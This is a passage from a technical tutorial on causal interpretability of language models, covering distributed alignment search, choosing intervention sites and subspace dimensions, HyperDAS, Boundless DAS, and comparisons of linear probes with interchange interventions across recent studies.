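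A search can also settle on a rotation that isn't the best one, because the loss may have several local optima (rotations that no small turn improves). The random starting point affects which one the search reaches. Both 2023 studies reported the best score from three seeds, which is slightly inflated unless it was measured on fresh data. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues checked the rotation on 200 examples after every 200 steps, kept the best version, and scored it on another 1,000 examples.

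We can also compare the subspaces that different seeds find. For single directions, we take the cosine of the angle between them and ignore its sign, because u and −u produce the same swap. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so even 0.5 would be strong agreement. For larger k, we compare the products PPᵀ. If different seeds score equally well with clearly different subspaces, the training pairs don't determine the subspace, much as the sixteen pairs of the AND network leave a nine-degree range of possible directions.

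### The same recipe in fifteen languages

Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (August 2026) used the small recipe in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* to test whether a model processes the same grammatical construction with the same internal mechanisms in different languages. They trained one direction at each layer and each position of a sentence template, for 100 steps with a batch size of 4. They trained only on items that the model handled competently and tested each direction on 100 held-out pairs.

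Boguraev and colleagues studied three constructions, one of which was agreement between subject and verb. In English, "The man near the cabinet" continues with "is", and "The men near the cabinet" continues with "are". The search finds a direction that switches the verb. They then used this direction, without further training, on Italian sentences, where it should change "è" to "sono". The other two constructions were pronouns that match the gender of a name ("Mary lied because she") and questions with a displaced object ("I know what she saw"). The experiments covered fifteen languages, though not every language in every construction, and four models with one to four billion parameters.

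The directions worked across languages in all three constructions and all four models. Their effect was significantly stronger than in two controls. One control replaced the correct verbs or pronouns with unrelated words such as "dog" and "run", and the other applied a direction to a different construction. Since the Italian verbs never appeared in the English training pairs, the search can't have succeeded just by learning which English words to promote. Boguraev and colleagues also consider it unlikely that the directions encode translations of particular words instead of grammar, because the directions worked with new answer words and transfer depended on how similar the languages' grammars are.

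The other main finding was that transfer was weaker between languages with a greater syntactic distance, at all nine template positions the study analysed. Language family predicted transfer less reliably, and it made no significant difference for the object questions. Languages with similar syntax also tend to share more tokens and more related words, and the study had too little data to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, since directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

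The amount of training data in a language seemed to matter less than expected. In mGPT, the only one of the four models with open training data, the languages that transferred well to others also tended to receive transfer well. These were mostly languages with syntax similar to that of many of the others. The correlations are suggestive at best, since they rest on only 7 to 13 languages per construction.

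## Choosing the site and the number of dimensions

Each training run finds the best directions for one site and one subspace dimension k. In basic DAS, the investigator chooses both by training with different sites and values of k and comparing the scores. A poor choice of either can produce a high IIA that reveals little about the variable.

### Searching over layers and tokens

Investigators usually train a separate subspace at each combination of layer and token position and measure its IIA on held-out pairs. They plot the scores on a heat map, with tokens from left to right and layers from bottom to top.

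Raw scores are hard to compare because the baseline differs between hypotheses. In the Alpaca study, Wu and colleagues coloured each cell by where its score fell between a baseline and the model's own accuracy:

scaled score = (IIA − baseline) / (task accuracy − baseline)

At layer 10 and token position 75, just after the price, the hypothesis with both boundaries had an IIA of 0.83. A random rotation scored 0.53 there and Alpaca's accuracy was 0.85, so the scaled score is 0.94. An IIA of 0.60 in the same cell would scale to only 0.22. The map also had a control column for the token just before the first digit of the price. The model has not processed any digits of the price at that point, so a score above the baseline there would suggest a mistake in the code or the data.

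The maps for the two successful hypotheses had high scores in the lower layers at tokens up to position 75, and in the upper layers at the last token. Scores dropped sharply at positions 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues concluded that Alpaca finishes the comparisons around position 75 and later copies the results to the last token. The maps for the two failed hypotheses had no such structure, and every position had a nonzero score.

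High scores in the lowest layer, or in the top layer at the last token, can occur without an intermediate variable. In the lowest layer, an activation contains little more than the token itself, so swapping it is much like editing the prompt. In the top layer, the activation at the last token determines the next word, so swapping all of it produces the source's answer. When Wu and colleagues changed the answers from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", the new map of scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the old one. Leaving out the top three layers at the last token raised this to 0.92, which suggests that the answer words are already mixed in with the variable in those layers.

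Muratore and Mathis ran a larger search for PSI in 2026, with 1,188 training runs on the MIB tasks. They covered every layer but only two or three fixed token positions per task. In the multiple-choice tasks, the best position was the answer symbol in early layers and the last token in late ones. Scores also depend on whether a paper reports the average over layers or the best layer. For example, the published DAS scores for the option position in Gemma-2 are 77% averaged over layers and 93% at the best layer.

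The highest score in a large grid also tends to overestimate the true IIA of its cell. Suppose 100 sites all have a true IIA of 0.60, and we measure each on 200 pairs. The standard error is about 0.035, and the highest of the 100 scores will typically be near 0.69 if the errors are independent. Choosing the site on one set of pairs and reporting its score on another avoids this bias.

A full grid can take a lot of computing time. Each Alpaca search took about an hour and a half, and all the experiments took roughly two weeks on sixteen A100 processors, or about 5,400 processor-hours. Muratore and Mathis used about 200 processor-hours for their whole project, with mostly smaller models and low-rank subspaces. Whole-state patching needs no training, so it can serve as a first pass for very large models. Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity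 in LLMs*, trained subspaces at every second layer of their smaller models. For their largest models, with up to 72 billion parameters, they chose layers by swapping whole activations on 200 examples.

This shortcut can miss good sites because patching a whole activation also overwrites information that should have been kept from the base input. For the option position in Gemma-2, whole-state patching reached 77% at its best layer, compared with 93% for DAS.

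### HyperDAS: a second network that picks the tokens

Fixed positions work poorly when the relevant token moves from prompt to prompt. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, trained a second network to choose the positions. It receives a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", along with a base prompt ("Vienna is in") and a source prompt ("I love Paris"). It then works in four steps:

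1. A transformer with eight blocks reads the description, attends to the language model's activations on both prompts, and produces one vector that encodes the concept.
2. The network uses this vector to score every pairing of a base token with a source token, and also the option of leaving a base token alone. Here it pairs "nna", the end of "Vienna", with "Paris".
3. It computes a second vector v from the concept vector and reflects a learned set of 128 directions with the matrix I − 2vvᵀ/(vᵀv). The reflection keeps the directions orthonormal, so one trained set can provide a different subspace for each concept.
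4. It exchanges the subspace at the chosen tokens, and the language model continues with "France".

A hard choice between tokens has no useful gradient, so during training the network takes a weighted mix of their activations, with weights between 0 and 1. At test time, it must pair tokens one to one. The network doesn't choose the layer, so Sun and colleagues repeated the search at every second layer of Llama3-8B and found the best results around layer 15.

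On RAVEL, a method's score is the average of how often a swap changes the targeted attribute and how often it leaves other attributes unchanged. HyperDAS averaged 84.7 over five kinds of entity, including cities, Nobel laureates and verbs. A version of DAS trained for both goals at the entity's last token averaged 76.0. In one comparison, HyperDAS used about 2.4 times as much compute.

The extra flexibility also means the second network can produce the correct labels without separating the two attributes. Sun and colleagues found that it could detect which attribute the base prompt asked about and skip the swap if this wasn't the targeted one. The answer then stayed the same, which matched the label. They prevented this by hiding the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

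The mixing weights also let the network pair one source token with many base tokens, so Sun and colleagues added a penalty to discourage this. Without the penalty, the network copied the source's last entity token over most of the base prompt. When the penalty was too strong, it blended many activations together. These two versions scored about 94% with mixed activations, as did the properly tuned version, but failed when they had to pair tokens one to one.

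The positions HyperDAS chooses are harder to interpret. For city names with three tokens, it nearly always read from the last token of the source name but wrote to the second-to-last token of the base name. If the attribute were stored in one place, we would expect it to read and write there. A version that treats both prompts alike averaged only 76.9, mostly because it did badly on verbs, though it did slightly better than the original on cities. At layer 29, HyperDAS often wrote to punctuation in prompts formatted as code. The punctuation may really store the attribute, or it may just be an effective place to influence the output. I would treat HyperDAS's choices as candidates and confirm them with an ordinary search at a fixed position.

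### When k is too large

The swap adds PPᵀ(h_s − h_b) to the base activation. When k equals the full width of the activation, P is a square orthogonal matrix and PPᵀ is the identity, so

h_new = h_b + (h_s − h_b) = h_s

When k equals the full width of the activation, the intervention patches the whole state, so the rotation has no effect and training can't improve the score. A perfect IIA would show that the site carries the variable along with everything else, but it wouldn't locate the variable within the activation. The same concern applies, less severely, when k is half the width.

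The AND network shows what an informative sweep looks like. The variable is the first input, and the score covers all sixteen pairs:

| k | What the swap exchanges | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 0.75 |
| 1 | The direction (0.94, 0.34) | 1.00 |
| 2 | The whole activation | 0.75 |

The score falls at k = 2 because the swap also copies the second input. But if we keep only the eight pairs in which base and source share the second input, whole-state patching gets every label right, and we can no longer tell from the sweep that k = 2 is too large. Small subspaces, such as the single directions used by Boguraev and colleagues, are therefore especially important with minimal pairs, which differ in only one feature.

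### Sweeping over k

The standard procedure is to train at k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with several seeds each, and plot the held-out IIA. The score usually rises and then levels off, and the investigator chooses the smallest k on the plateau. Held-out pairs are essential because each extra direction adds thousands of trainable parameters, which can fit chance patterns in the training pairs. Larger subspaces may need more training steps.

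For example, *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) varies the number of directions DAS uses to study how Qwen2.5-3B picks the context, such as a painting, from which to take a value. DAS succeeded on 0.883 of the swaps with one direction, 0.967 with two, and 1.000 with four, eight or sixteen. Directions built without training scored about 0.58. The score stops rising at four directions, but one direction already provides over 70% of the possible gain over 0.58.

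Noise can make it hard to see where a plateau begins, so some researchers set a threshold in advance. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) compared k = 16, 22 and 32 on addition and subtraction problems given as text or as images. It chose the smallest k that kept 90% of the score at k = 32 in all four conditions. Sixteen directions fell short in two of them, so it used 22. This rule works only if the score has levelled off by the largest k tried. The same rule would give two directions instead of four for the Qwen sweep.

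Sometimes no plateau appears. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) used a different method to find subspaces of 64 to 2,048 dimensions in Llama-3.1 70B. The effect of swapping them kept growing as the number of dimensions increased. But at 2,048 dimensions the subspaces were much less consistent across contexts, so some of the added directions probably carried details of particular prompts. In such cases, consistency across contexts may be a better guide to k than the size of the effect.

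The score also has to measure what the model does. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) searched for a subspace that encodes whether a model's answer is correct, and the best number of dimensions was between 1 and 5 in all five models. In four of them, 32 dimensions did worse. But the paper scored swaps by whether they changed a separate classifier's prediction. The results suggest the information is compact but don't establish how many dimensions the model itself uses.

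Even a k that works well can overstate the size of the variable, because some of the k directions may have little or no effect. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) trained DAS at ranks from 1 to 64 and found that the directions beyond the first added almost no effect.

The exact k may matter less for comparing hypotheses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) varied the total number of dimensions from 256 to 2,048, and the ranking of three hypotheses stayed the same. An algorithm with two variables and 1,024 dimensions also beat one with four variables and 2,048 dimensions. Both had 512 dimensions per variable, so that number can't explain the difference.

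### What to expect from the variable

The sweep can start at a number of dimensions based on how many values the variable can take. Suppose the model represents each value by a typical activation, and everything else about the input varies independently. To change one value into another, the swap has to add the difference between their typical activations. A yes-or-no variable has only one such difference, so one direction should be enough.

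If a variable has m values, the differences between their representations span at most m − 1 dimensions, because every difference can be made by adding or subtracting the differences between the first value and each of the others. The option position in a four-choice question should therefore need no more than three dimensions. It may need fewer if the values lie in a simpler arrangement. For example, a quantity that the model stores along a line needs only one, however many values it has.

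Cyclic variables such as weekdays or months often need two dimensions, because a circle lies in a plane. Suppose a model stores the seasons at four points on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). If we replace only spring's first coordinate with summer's, the result is (0, 0), which is equally far from all four seasons. Replacing both coordinates gives summer. A model may also combine several circles, such as one that repeats every ten numbers and another that repeats every two. Each circle adds at most two dimensions.

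These numbers are only guides. If the typical activation for "yes" depends on the topic of the prompt, one direction may not work for every topic. The bound is also of little use for a variable like the city's country, which has nearly two hundred values. Researchers often use more dimensions than the argument suggests. For example, MIB used DAS with k = 16 for the four option positions at one Gemma-2 site.

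### Learning the width with Boundless DAS

Boundless DAS, which Wu and colleagues introduced in the Alpaca study, replaces the sweep over k with a width that gradient descent can adjust. It still trains a full rotation, but it multiplies the rotated coordinates by a soft mask. For a variable that occupies the coordinates between boundaries a and b, the mask value at coordinate i is

mᵢ = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((b − i)/β), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

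The function σ is the sigmoid, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first sigmoid switches the mask on after a, and the second switches it off after b. The temperature β controls how gradual the switches are. Each rotated coordinate of the new activation is mᵢ times the source's value plus (1 − mᵢ) times the base's value.

With boundaries at 0 and 2.5, and coordinates counted from zero as in the published code, the mask is:

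| Coordinate i | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

For coordinate 2 at β = 1, the sigmoids are σ(2) = 0.88 and σ(0.5) = 0.62, and their product is 0.55. At β = 0.1, they are σ(20), which is almost 1, and σ(5) = 0.99. Coordinate 0 stays near one half because it lies on the lower boundary. This hardly matters among 4,096 coordinates, but in a small example we need a rule for whether the final rounding includes it.

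Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. At 50, the mask takes about 220 coordinates to fall from 0.9 to 0.1 at its upper edge, so many coordinates influence the gradient for the boundary. At 0.1, it takes less than one. After training, they set every mask value to 0 or 1 and measured the IIA with an ordinary subspace interchange. Setting the values to 0 or 1 is necessary because a coordinate that is 55% source and 45% base may have a value that neither run produced.

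For n dimensions and m variables, Wu and colleagues give the complexity as O(m), compared with O(n × m) for DAS. Testing every k for a 1,024-dimensional activation would require 1,024 DAS runs, while Boundless DAS needs one. The difference is smaller in practice. For a 4,096-dimensional activation, trying only powers of two takes 13 runs, and those with small k take little compute. The low-rank matrices for k = 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 have about 127,000 entries in total, while the full rotation has 16.8 million.

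The learned width is also not necessarily the smallest that works, because the published objective is only the cross-entropy, with no penalty for a wide mask. In the successful Alpaca runs, each variable took up 5 to 10% of the activation, or about 200 to 400 dimensions, which is a lot for a yes-or-no value. In the unsuccessful runs, the width shrank to zero, which suggests that the search found nothing to copy.

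Wu and colleagues also forced the subspaces to have equal widths when an algorithm had two variables. If one variable needed 10 dimensions and the other 200, no single width could suit both. The method also tests only one site at a time, so researchers still have to search the grid of layers and tokens. Trinley and colleagues used the same temperature schedule in 2026 and still had to search over layers.

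### The two original experiments

The first DAS experiments, from 2023, varied the site and the number of dimensions, k. In the equality task, Geiger and colleagues searched all three layers of the network for the two variables that record whether each pair of objects is equal.

| Neurons per layer | k per variable | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
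| 16 | 2 | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 2 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 4 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| 32 | 16 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.53 |

For comparison, the brute-force search reached 0.60 in layer 1. DAS scored near 0.50 in layer 3, as we would expect if only the final answer were left there, because copying the source's answer would match the label about half the time.

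In the 16-neuron network, two variables with eight dimensions each fill the whole layer. The perfect score shows that the layer can be divided into two halves, one for each relation, but not that a relation needs eight dimensions. Two dimensions per variable already gave 0.97.

A separate search for only the left pair's relation reached 0.90 with eight dimensions, although the search for both relations had found an eight-dimensional subspace that must work almost perfectly for the left one. If both searches used the same trained network, the single-variable search missed a better subspace, so a low score can come from a failure of the optimisation even in a network this small.

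The second experiment searched BERT for the relation between two words, such as "taxi" and "car", and for whether the sentences contain a negation. A rotation over all tokens would have been too large, so Geiger and colleagues searched only at the token that BERT uses for its final classification.

| k per variable | Both variables: layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 | Word relation alone: layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 11 |
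|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 128 | 0.65 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the word relation alone, the score in layer 9 was 1.00 at every size. The plateau therefore starts at or below 64, the smallest size tested, but we can't determine from this sweep exactly where.

Each of these scores is the best of three runs on training pairs. This is a minor problem for the equality network, whose rotation has at most 1,024 entries and was trained on 640,000 pairs, but a more serious one for BERT, where a rotation with about 590,000 entries was trained on 10,000 pairs for the word relation. Geiger and colleagues also tried DAS on untrained equality networks. DAS found nothing in small ones, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input.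 A wide enough layer apparently contains some directions that work by chance.

### Testing whether a subspace splits

A perfect IIA still leaves open what is inside the subspace. The relation between "taxi" and "car" follows from the two words, so a subspace that stores both words would pass every test for the relation. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by training a second rotation inside the first:

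1. Train a subspace for the relation, with directions P, and freeze it.
2. Choose a simpler variable that might be stored inside, such as the identity of one word, and prepare counterfactual labels for it.
3. Train a matrix Q that selects half of the k dimensions within the subspace. The swap is now h_new = h_b + PQQᵀPᵀ(h_s − h_b).
4. Measure the IIA for the simpler variable.

In the equality network, the simpler variable was the identity of the first object. The second rotation scored at chance (0.50 or 0.51) at every size, though only the results from k = 2 upwards are informative, because at k = 1 there is nothing to split. In BERT, the second rotation scored 0.97 for subspaces of 64 and 128 dimensions and 0.98 for 256, so Geiger and colleagues interpreted the subspace as a record of the two words. BERT presumably compares the words only at a later step.

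The test can be ambiguous because swapping one word can give the same label as swapping the relation. Only pairs where the two labels differ can separate these explanations. A failure to split also rules out only the part that the investigator looked for. For example, the equality subspace doesn't seem to contain the first object's identity, but it could contain something nobody tested for.

It is therefore safer to call the result "a subspace that is sufficient for the relation" than "the relation". The distinction matters most when k is large, because 64 dimensions can easily encode two words, whereas a single direction can hold much less beyond a yes-or-no value. When a small subspace's IIA is only a few points below a large one's, the small one is usually easier to interpret.

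## How the objective differs from a probe's

A linear probe and a DAS search with k = 1 both take activations from one site and return one direction, but they choose it by different criteria. A direction that is excellent for a probe can have no effect when we swap the activations' components along it.

### Two losses

To train a probe, the investigator runs the model once on each input, stores the activation h, and notes the variable's value z. For a yes-or-no variable, the probe gives "yes" the probability σ(a·h + c), where σ is the sigmoid function. Training adjusts the weights a and the constant c to minimise

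L(a, c) = −(1/N) × Σ log q(z | h)

where q(z | h) is the probability that the probe gives to the true value. The weights, scaled to length one, are the probe's direction. The layers above the site play no part in this. If they ignored the activation entirely, the loss would be the same.

The DAS loss, by contrast, is the cross-entropy between the model's output after the swap and the counterfactual label. It includes no prediction of the variable z, which affects the loss only by determining that label. A direction has a low loss if swapping it makes the model output the counterfactual label.

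In the carry example, a probe learns to output 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47. DAS looks for a direction where replacing the value from 17 + 25 with the value from 30 + 47 changes the model's answer from 42 to 32.

### The effect of swapping one direction

A short calculation shows how the two criteria are related. Let Δ = h_s − h_b be the difference between the source and base activations. Swapping a direction d of length one adds (d·Δ) d to the base activation. We can measure the output as the log-odds of the counterfactual label against the base's own answer, and let w be the gradient of this output with respect to the activation. A small change v in the activation changes the output by about w·v, so

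effect of swapping d ≈ (d·w)(d·Δ)

*Whose Effect Is It?* proves this formula to first order, with w taken halfway between the two activations, neglecting any curvature in the layers above the site. The formula is exact for the AND network because its output is linear. For the pair used earlier, w = (1, 1) and Δ = (0.94, 0.34). Swapping along (0.94, 0.34) changes the output by 1.28 × 1 = 1.28, from −1.20 to 0.08.

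The separation, d·Δ, measures how far apart the two activations lie along d, and the sensitivity, d·w, measures how strongly the output responds to movement along d. A probe's loss depends on the separation relative to how much activations vary among inputs with the same value of z, but not on the sensitivity. The gradient gives the direction of greatest sensitivity, even if the variable never changes the activation along that direction. The loss in DAS depends on the product of the separation and the sensitivity.

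Suppose Δ = (4, 1) and w = (0, 1). The variable mostly changes the first number, but the output depends only on the second. Suppose that among inputs with the same value of z, the first number has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 5. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (4, 0.04), which is almost the same direction as (1, 0).

| Direction d | Which method picks it | Separation d·Δ | Sensitivity d·w | Effect |
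|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Probe (almost exactly) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.97, 0.24) | Difference of means | 4.12 | 0.24 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | Gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The probe has made no mistake here, because the first number really is the better indicator of the variable. The output just doesn't depend on it. DAS would reject (1, 0) and move toward a direction with both separation and sensitivity. (The largest product belongs to a direction between Δ and w, and it exceeds the effect of swapping the whole activation, a complication for a later section.)

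### Directions computed from the activations alone

Several simpler methods also choose a direction without running the layers above the site. One is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for "no" from the average for "yes". It doesn't take into account the noise that led the probe to (1, 0), so it keeps the small part of Δ that affects the output. *Whose Effect Is It?* shows that if the activation changes along the same direction in every pair, this method has the same first-order effect as swapping the whole activation. In the example, both effects are 1.

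Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) multiplies the difference of means by the inverse of the covariance matrix, which reduces the weight of noisy directions. In the example, this gives (4, 0.04) again. Principal component analysis (PCA) uses no labels and picks the direction in which the activations vary most. Here it would choose something close to (0, 1) because the second number is so noisy, and the swap would work only by luck.

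Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much such directions matter to the output of four models with seven to nine billion parameters. Their experiments used steering, which adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the activation instead of copying a value from another run. The separation then drops out of the formula and only the sensitivity is left. They split it into three factors:

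- Capacity is how much the output changes at all when the activation moves along the direction.
- Responsiveness is high when the words that express the concept already have some probability but are not yet certain.
- Alignment is how well the change in the output favours those words over others.

One study tested 50 concepts on 16,000 passages of web text and compared cases in the top and bottom quarters for capacity, responsiveness and alignment. When the other two factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. When alignment was low, steering toward a concept could make that concept less likely.

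Capacity is concentrated in a small part of the activation, with a median of 23 to 47 effective directions, depending on the model. Difference-of-means directions had 26% more capacity than probe directions. Shafran and Geva then trained probes that could use only the 128 directions with the most capacity for each concept. The median improvement in steering ranged from 17% in Llama to 118% in Gemma, while detection accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. An ordinary probe apparently gives considerable weight to directions that help slightly with detection but hardly affect the output. The restricted probes often steered about as well as the difference of means, which requires no training.

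The most effective direction for a concept also varied between passages, and in most of the models two such directions had a cosine below 0.2. This could be a problem for DAS too, because it has to find one subspace for all pairs. The problem is presumably milder when every pair follows the same sentence template.

### Removing what a probe finds

Another way to test whether a model uses the information a probe detects is to delete that information. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech, projected the probe's directions out of the activations, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words.

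To first order, deleting a direction d changes the output by −(d·w)(d·h), so the sensitivity matters here as it does in a swap. In the two-dimensional example, the first round deletes (1, 0) and the output stays the same. The second round deletes (0, 1), which changes the output and reduces the activation to zero.

Probes could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label. But deleting this information barely changed word prediction accuracy, which was 94.0% in the intact model and 94.2% after the deletion. Deleting coarse part-of-speech tags lowered it from 94.1% to 61.9%. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much deletion hurt word prediction. The activations tested came from the end of the network, just before word prediction, so BERT may well use phrase boundaries in earlier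 layers.

The procedure's main weakness is how much it deletes. Elazar and colleagues therefore also removed an equal number of random directions and, in another test, gave the deleted labels back to the model to see whether its performance recovered. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment and compared the iterated probes with mean projection, which uses the class averages to compute and remove one direction per class. The intact model predicted 94.1% of words correctly.

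| Property | Iterated probes: projections | Accuracy after removal | Random removal | Mean projection: projections | Accuracy after removal | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 779 | 8.7 | 4.7 | 41 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| Fine part of speech | 765 | 14.6 | 4.9 | 45 | 65.4 | 93.9 |
| Coarse part of speech | 240 | 73.0 | 90.2 | 12 | 86.9 | 94.1 |

A BERT activation has only 768 dimensions, so the iterated probes destroyed nearly all of it for two of the three properties, and random deletion did even more damage. Mean projection passed the random control for all three properties, as did LEACE, which provably removes all linearly readable information about a property. BERT does seem to use these properties, but in this replication the iterated probes could not have shown this for the two where random deletion did more damage.

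With a good control, deletion is a real test of use, though like any erasure it doesn't predict a particular new answer.

### Control tasks with random labels

A probe can also score highly by learning the task itself. To test for this, Hewitt and Liang's *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) trained a second probe on a control task in which every word had a random label, so that "love" might always count as a noun and "run" always as an adjective. The model can't have learned these labels, so the second probe can only succeed by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. For part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

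*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that this control is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best solution is to memorise each word's label. A control is more useful if it matches the suspected shortcut.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in an activation from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising the position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the true labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers beat the shuffled version, by an average of 0.28 in Llama-3.1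 8B and 0.26 in Qwen2.5 7B, on a scale where chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

Testing a probe on random labels does not rule out that it is detecting another variable that correlates with the one of interest. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, point out that many words nearly always belong to one grammatical category, so a probe for the category may be detecting the word's identity instead. DAS has the same problem, as the BERT experiment on word relations showed. With both methods, researchers can address it mostly by choosing their data carefully.

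### The CausalGym comparison

In 2024, Arora and colleagues used a benchmark called CausalGym to compare probes, DAS and simpler methods. Each method finds a direction in the model's activations, and they measured how swapping the values along that direction between two sentences affected the model's output. CausalGym has 29 tasks, nearly all adapted from an existing collection of grammar tests. The sentences in each pair differ in one feature that changes the next word. For example, "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" can continue with "any", while the same sentence starting with "The" calls for "some".

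Arora and colleagues used seven methods to find directions in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Each method produced one direction for every layer and every part of the sentence template. The researchers then made the same one-dimensional swap with each direction on 100 held-out pairs and measured the log odds-ratio. They scored each layer by its most effective sentence part and averaged the layer scores to get the overall score.

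They also adapted control tasks to swaps. In a task where the next word is "he" or "she", they replaced these answers with "dog" and "give". Selectivity here is the log odds-ratio on the real task minus that on the control task. The results for the largest model were:

| Method | Log odds-ratio | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 2.91 | 2.85 |
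| k-means (two clusters, no labels) | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| LDA | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had the largest effect in all nine models, and probes came second. In the largest model, DAS scored 9.95, which means a typical swap changed the odds by a factor of about 21,000, compared with about 30 for the probe. LDA did little better than a random direction, although it uses the labels. One likely reason is that it favours directions with little variation. These can separate the classes reliably even if the separation is tiny, but a tiny separation makes the swap weak.

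DAS lost its lead when the control tasks were taken into account. It was the most selective method only in the three smallest models, and in the third its margin over probes was negligible (2.87 against 2.86). Probes were more selective than DAS in models with at least 160 million parameters, and the difference of means was also more selective than DAS in models with at least 1.4 billion.

The formula helps explain this. Replacing "he" and "she" with "dog" and "give" changes w but not Δ, because the inputs stay the same. A probe trained on the same two classes returns the same direction, and there is no particular reason to expect that direction to affect "dog" or "give". DAS trains on the new answers, so it can search for a direction along which the classes differ and which also promotes the new words. Arora and colleagues concluded that much of DAS's advantage comes from access to the model's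 outputs during training. DAS also found effects in an untrained model with random weights.

It would be too harsh to read the selectivity scores as a ranking of which directions are real. They show that DAS is able to learn an arbitrary mapping, but not how much it relied on that ability in the real tasks. The raw scores are no fairer as a ranking, because DAS is the only one of the seven methods whose training rewards what the benchmark measures. (*Whose Effect Is It?* has since re-examined these scores, with results that belong to a later section.)

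The methods' results were more similar for location. In two tasks that Arora and colleagues studied closely in the one-billion-parameter model, swaps with probe directions and with DAS directions were effective at mostly the same parts of the sentence at each layer. In the "any" task, the swaps were effective at "that" in early layers, "has" in the middle layers, and "landed" in later ones.

### Readable but not used: evidence from 2026

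More recent studies have examined which parts of a probe's direction affect the output. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, applied a published probe for whether a statement is true to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. The probe separated true from false statements almost perfectly. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite each activation at layer 20 as a sum of a few active features, each with a fixed direction.

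The researchers ranked the 16,384 features in two ways: by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to the feature. The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. They then removed features from the activation and counted how often the model's answer flipped.

Features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13% of answers when Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of them, and 27% when they removed 54. Equal numbers of features from the probe's list alone flipped 6%, and random features flipped 1%. The probe-only features mainly changed the probe's own reading. Repeated runs with 16 features per set gave a fuller comparison:

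| Features removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The gradient alone was as poor a guide as alignment with the probe. We would expect this from the product formula, although removing a feature isn't quite the same as swapping a direction. The best set still came from the probe. Tiwari and colleagues chose it by combining each feature's alignment with the probe and how active the feature was, without using the model's answers. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1%.

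So this probe's direction does affect the output, and the paper's title slightly overstates its evidence. But the probe's weights alone are not enough to identify the important features. The gap was also smaller on held-out data, where the features high on both lists flipped 12.2% of answers and the probe-only features flipped 8.5%. The study covers one model and one layer.

The carry test in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* is a simpler case. At the last token of the prompt, linear probes recovered the incoming carry with 71% accuracy in one version of Olmo-3-7B and 74% in another, averaged over layers. Always guessing the more common value gives 57%. To see whether this direction controls the answer, the study set the activation's component along it to the average for the opposite carry:

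h_new = h + (μ_opposite − u·h) u

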